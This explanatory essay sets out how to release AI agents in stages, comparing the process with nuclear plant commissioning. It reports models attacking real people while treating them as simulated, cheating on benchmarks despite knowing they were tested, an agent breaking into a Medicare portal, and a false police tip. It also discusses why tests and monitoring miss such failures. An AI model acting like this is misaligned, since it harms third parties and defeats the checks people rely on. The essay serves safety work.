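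Models also make the reverse mistake of treating real targets as simulated. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore advises testers to take bad behavior seriously even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

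Models' ability to recognize tests is a serious problem for laboratory testing, but it is also an argument for raising access in steps. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the reasons why most evaluations are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave in use. A limited release consists of real work, so there is no test to recognize. Simulations that replay conversations come close to real use in this respect. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100 percent of the tasks in traditional test sets.

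To preserve this advantage, developers should keep the model's instructions and tools as similar as possible from one level to the next, and should not tell the model that it is in a trial. A model that behaved well until it had wide access would still pass every earlier level. Simulations that offer the model more power than it really has could give some warning, if they are realistic enough.

### New versions every few months

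Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five months after Fable 5. Flamanville 3 took about three times as long to get from first criticality to full power. A developer that spent that long on the staged release of one model would finish after its customers had moved on to a newer one.

Test results can become outdated even faster than that. Four days before Fable 5.2 came out, peralice reported that models often kept cheating when it was obvious that they were in a test. Adding the line about the benchmark to Fable 5.1's instructions only reduced its cheating from 57 to 53 percent, but Fable 5.2 behaved differently.

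OpenAI tested a similar assumption by using the previous model's rates of bad behavior to forecast the next model's. For behaviors whose rates changed by at least half, these forecasts were much worse than the simulation's. Reusing the old rates works for behaviors whose rates stay the same, but nobody knows beforehand which those will be.

As with tests done only on the first plant, whether a result carries over to a new model depends on what the test measured. If engineers showed that a payment system rejects any transfer above $500, that result still holds for a new model as long as the payment system is unchanged, but a result about how often the old model attempted larger transfers does not. Changes to the instructions, tools or memory can also alter behavior, so they should count as design changes even if the model has the same name.

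AI developers have two advantages over nuclear utilities. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so one copy can't have a construction defect that the others lack, such as a pipe support missing from one plant. Tests are also easier to repeat. A utility will not run a full-load rejection test on a reactor 10,000 times, but a developer can replay 10,000 old sessions with a new model overnight and look at the ones that came out differently. A new version could then move through the early levels faster than the first one did.

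### What a clean record can prove

Suppose an agent completes 30,000 sessions without a serious failure. If the true failure rate is p, and the sessions are independent, the chance of n clean sessions in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set this chance to 5 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small p the answer is:

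p ≈ 3/n

After 30,000 sessions without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so a million more sessions could still produce about 100 failures.

| Clean sessions | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in the next million |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

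The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the clean record alone cannot show that. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions has a 74 percent chance of not appearing in the first 30,000.

The formula also helps a developer choose the size of each step. A next level with ten times as many sessions as the clean record could bring up to 30 failures, however long the record is. One with twice as many could bring up to six. A developer that can tolerate six wrong refunds but not 30 should choose the smaller step. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, no practical number of clean sessions is enough, and the developer has to limit what the agent can do.

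Real sessions are rarely independent. If 50 companies each use the agent for one repetitive task, 30,000 sessions may contain little more information than 50. In the worst case, where all of a company's sessions succeed or fail together, the bound is 3/50, or 6 percent. Attackers make the problem worse, because they look for a request that makes the agent fail and then repeat it.

Simulation is less useful for rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A behavior at that limit would occur 500 times a day in a service that handles 100 million messages daily. A failure that happens once in ten million messages has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI therefore continues to use adversarial tests, in which people or programs actively try to make the model fail.

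### Failures that surface months later

The 3/n formula assumes that someone notices every failure by the time of the review. In 2026 that was sometimes far from true.

In the early hours of June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on September 10. The agency's staff first saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

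The company took up to 54 days to find the breach, and the portal's owner heard about it after 83 days. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident in internal training and evaluation, so even a perfect staged release to customers would have started too late to prevent it.

Anthropic was also slow to find and report a false tip its Claude Haiku 4.5 model had sent to a Philadelphia police website in July.

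A hold provides little evidence of safety if it is shorter than the usual delay before failures are discovered. Suppose an agent completes 30,000 sessions in a 30-day hold, and failures take an average of 60 days to discover. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, only about 21 percent of the failures during the hold will be known when it ends. A record with no known failures is then equivalent to about 6,400 failure-free sessions instead of 30,000. The upper bound on the failure rate rises to roughly 1 in 2,100 sessions, so the next million sessions could include about 470 failures instead of 100.

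If the developer waits another 60 days before judging those sessions, it will know of about 71 percent of the failures. But checking the records more closely is usually better than waiting longer. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach, although the agent's actions were in the records from the start. Evidence takes time to develop when fuel rods wear through over two years, but an AI agent's logs may already contain it, so a developer that reviews them daily can justify a much shorter hold. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, which would have been too short to reveal the Medicare breach at the speed OpenAI found it.

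### Objections to staged release itself

A staged release may add little protection when a new model is barely more capable than those already available, because someone who wants to misuse it could do nearly as much with an older one. If the developer has also tested the model thoroughly, left a safety margin and monitored for misuse, a slow release mostly duplicates those protections.

This is a fair argument for small updates, but it depends on the other safeguards being good, and pre-release tests of recent models have become harder to trust. Many small advances can also add up to a large one. A slightly better model may also come with much wider permissions. In that case, the developer should raise the permissions in steps, even if it releases the model in a single step.

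A stronger objection is that the main danger comes from the company's internal use of a model, which delaying public release does not prevent. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that a developer's most capable model may help build its successor before the public has access to it. If that model has the wrong goals, it could pass them on to its successor before any public test begins. According to the essay, Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on February 24, weeks before outside organizations received a preview.

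Delaying public release would also leave outsiders with less understanding of what AI can do. Researchers could not study the newest models, and governments would be slower to notice a dangerous change. According to the essay, releasing a model to a few partners would probably do little to improve outsiders' understanding. The essay recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and its own use of the model.

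The essay concedes that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, because defenders have time to fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tools. The effect over several years is less clear, because society may be unprepared for a large jump when it comes. The essay also calls it plausible that the biggest downside of public release is helping competitors build powerful AI faster, but its guess is that the benefits outweigh this.

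The reactor model can survive this objection, but the steps should begin before customers get access to an AI model. A reactor's core becomes hazardous when it starts running, whether or not the plant has sold any electricity. Giving customers access is more like connecting the generator to the grid, a later step. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI models in internal use could have wider permissions than public ones while regulators know nothing about them.

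The essay goes further for models that can almost automate AI research, proposing that companies release them to the public before using them for that research, so that they first work where less is at stake. That would reverse the usual order, and it would be a bad idea for a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon. It would be safer to restrict both public release and use in AI research until the safeguards for such a model are ready.

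### A constructed example: an agent that pays invoices

This example is fictional, including its numbers. A developer has built an AI agent that reads suppliers' invoices, checks them against orders and pays them. The developer's staff have already tried the agent on their own company's invoices, with a person approving each payment.

The developer distinguishes ordinary errors from serious failures. An ordinary error is a payment of the wrong amount, which the customer can usually correct. A serious failure is a payment to the wrong account, or any use of a computer system the agent isn't permitted to enter. The developer replays old invoices and forecasts one ordinary error per 1,000. It investigates if the actual rate is less than half or more than twice the forecast. A single serious failure stops the expansion.

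| Level | What the agent may do | Invoices in 30 days | Predicted ordinary errors | Acceptable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft payments for 20 companies, whose employees approve each one | 30,000 | 30 | 15–60 |
| 2 | Pay invoices of up to $500 by itself | 20,000 | 20 | 10–40 |
| 3 | The same for 200 companies | 200,000 | 200 | 100–400 |
| 4 | Pay invoices of up to $5,000 by itself | 280,000 | 280 | 140–560 |

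Each step changes only one thing: first the agent's autonomy, then the number of customers, then the size of the payments. Finding too few errors also leads to an investigation, because the employees who check the payments may have stopped looking carefully.

The developer uses the 3/n formula to estimate how many payments could go to the wrong account at the next level if none did at the current level. It does not add Level 1 sessions to the later ones, since an agent might behave differently when a person approves every payment.

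| Level | Possible wrong payments | Possible loss | Who approves entry | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None without an employee's approval | – | The developer's safety reviewer | Switch the agent off |
| 2 | 2 | $1,000 | The reviewer and the 20 customers | Return to drafting |
| 3 | 30 | $15,000 | The reviewer and an outside auditor | Return to drafting |
| 4 | 4 | $21,000 | The reviewer, the auditor and the customers' banks | Lower the limit to $500, or return to drafting |

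The reviewer does not report to the sales department, and the auditor can refuse approval. Both see the list of unexplained errors as well as the totals.

Before Level 2, the team cuts off the agent's access to the bank in the middle of a batch to check that payments stop within a minute. The banks also hold each payment for 24 hours, so at Level 3 about 6,700 payments would be waiting at any time, and the team could still cancel them.

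**The length of the hold** depends on how soon someone notices a wrong payment. Nearly all suppliers complain about one within 45 days, so if the developer relies on complaints, each hold has to last 75 days, with 30 to handle the invoices and 45 to wait. The four levels would take 300 days, and the underlying model would probably be out of date before the end. If staff instead confirm each recipient's account with the supplier within a week, each hold takes 37 days and the whole program takes 148.

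Suppose Levels 1 and 2 go well, but on the twelfth day of Level 3 a check shows that the agent has paid $480 to a criminal who sent a forged invoice with a new account number. The team returns all 200 companies to drafting and cancels the payments still waiting at the banks. Engineers discover that the agent accepts a new account number if the message quotes a genuine order.

The 20,000 clean payments at Level 2 did not rule this out, because no criminal had heard of the agent yet. The engineers block account changes unless an employee confirms them by phone. They replay the earlier invoices with 500 forged ones, and the reviewer and the auditor let the agent restart at Level 2.
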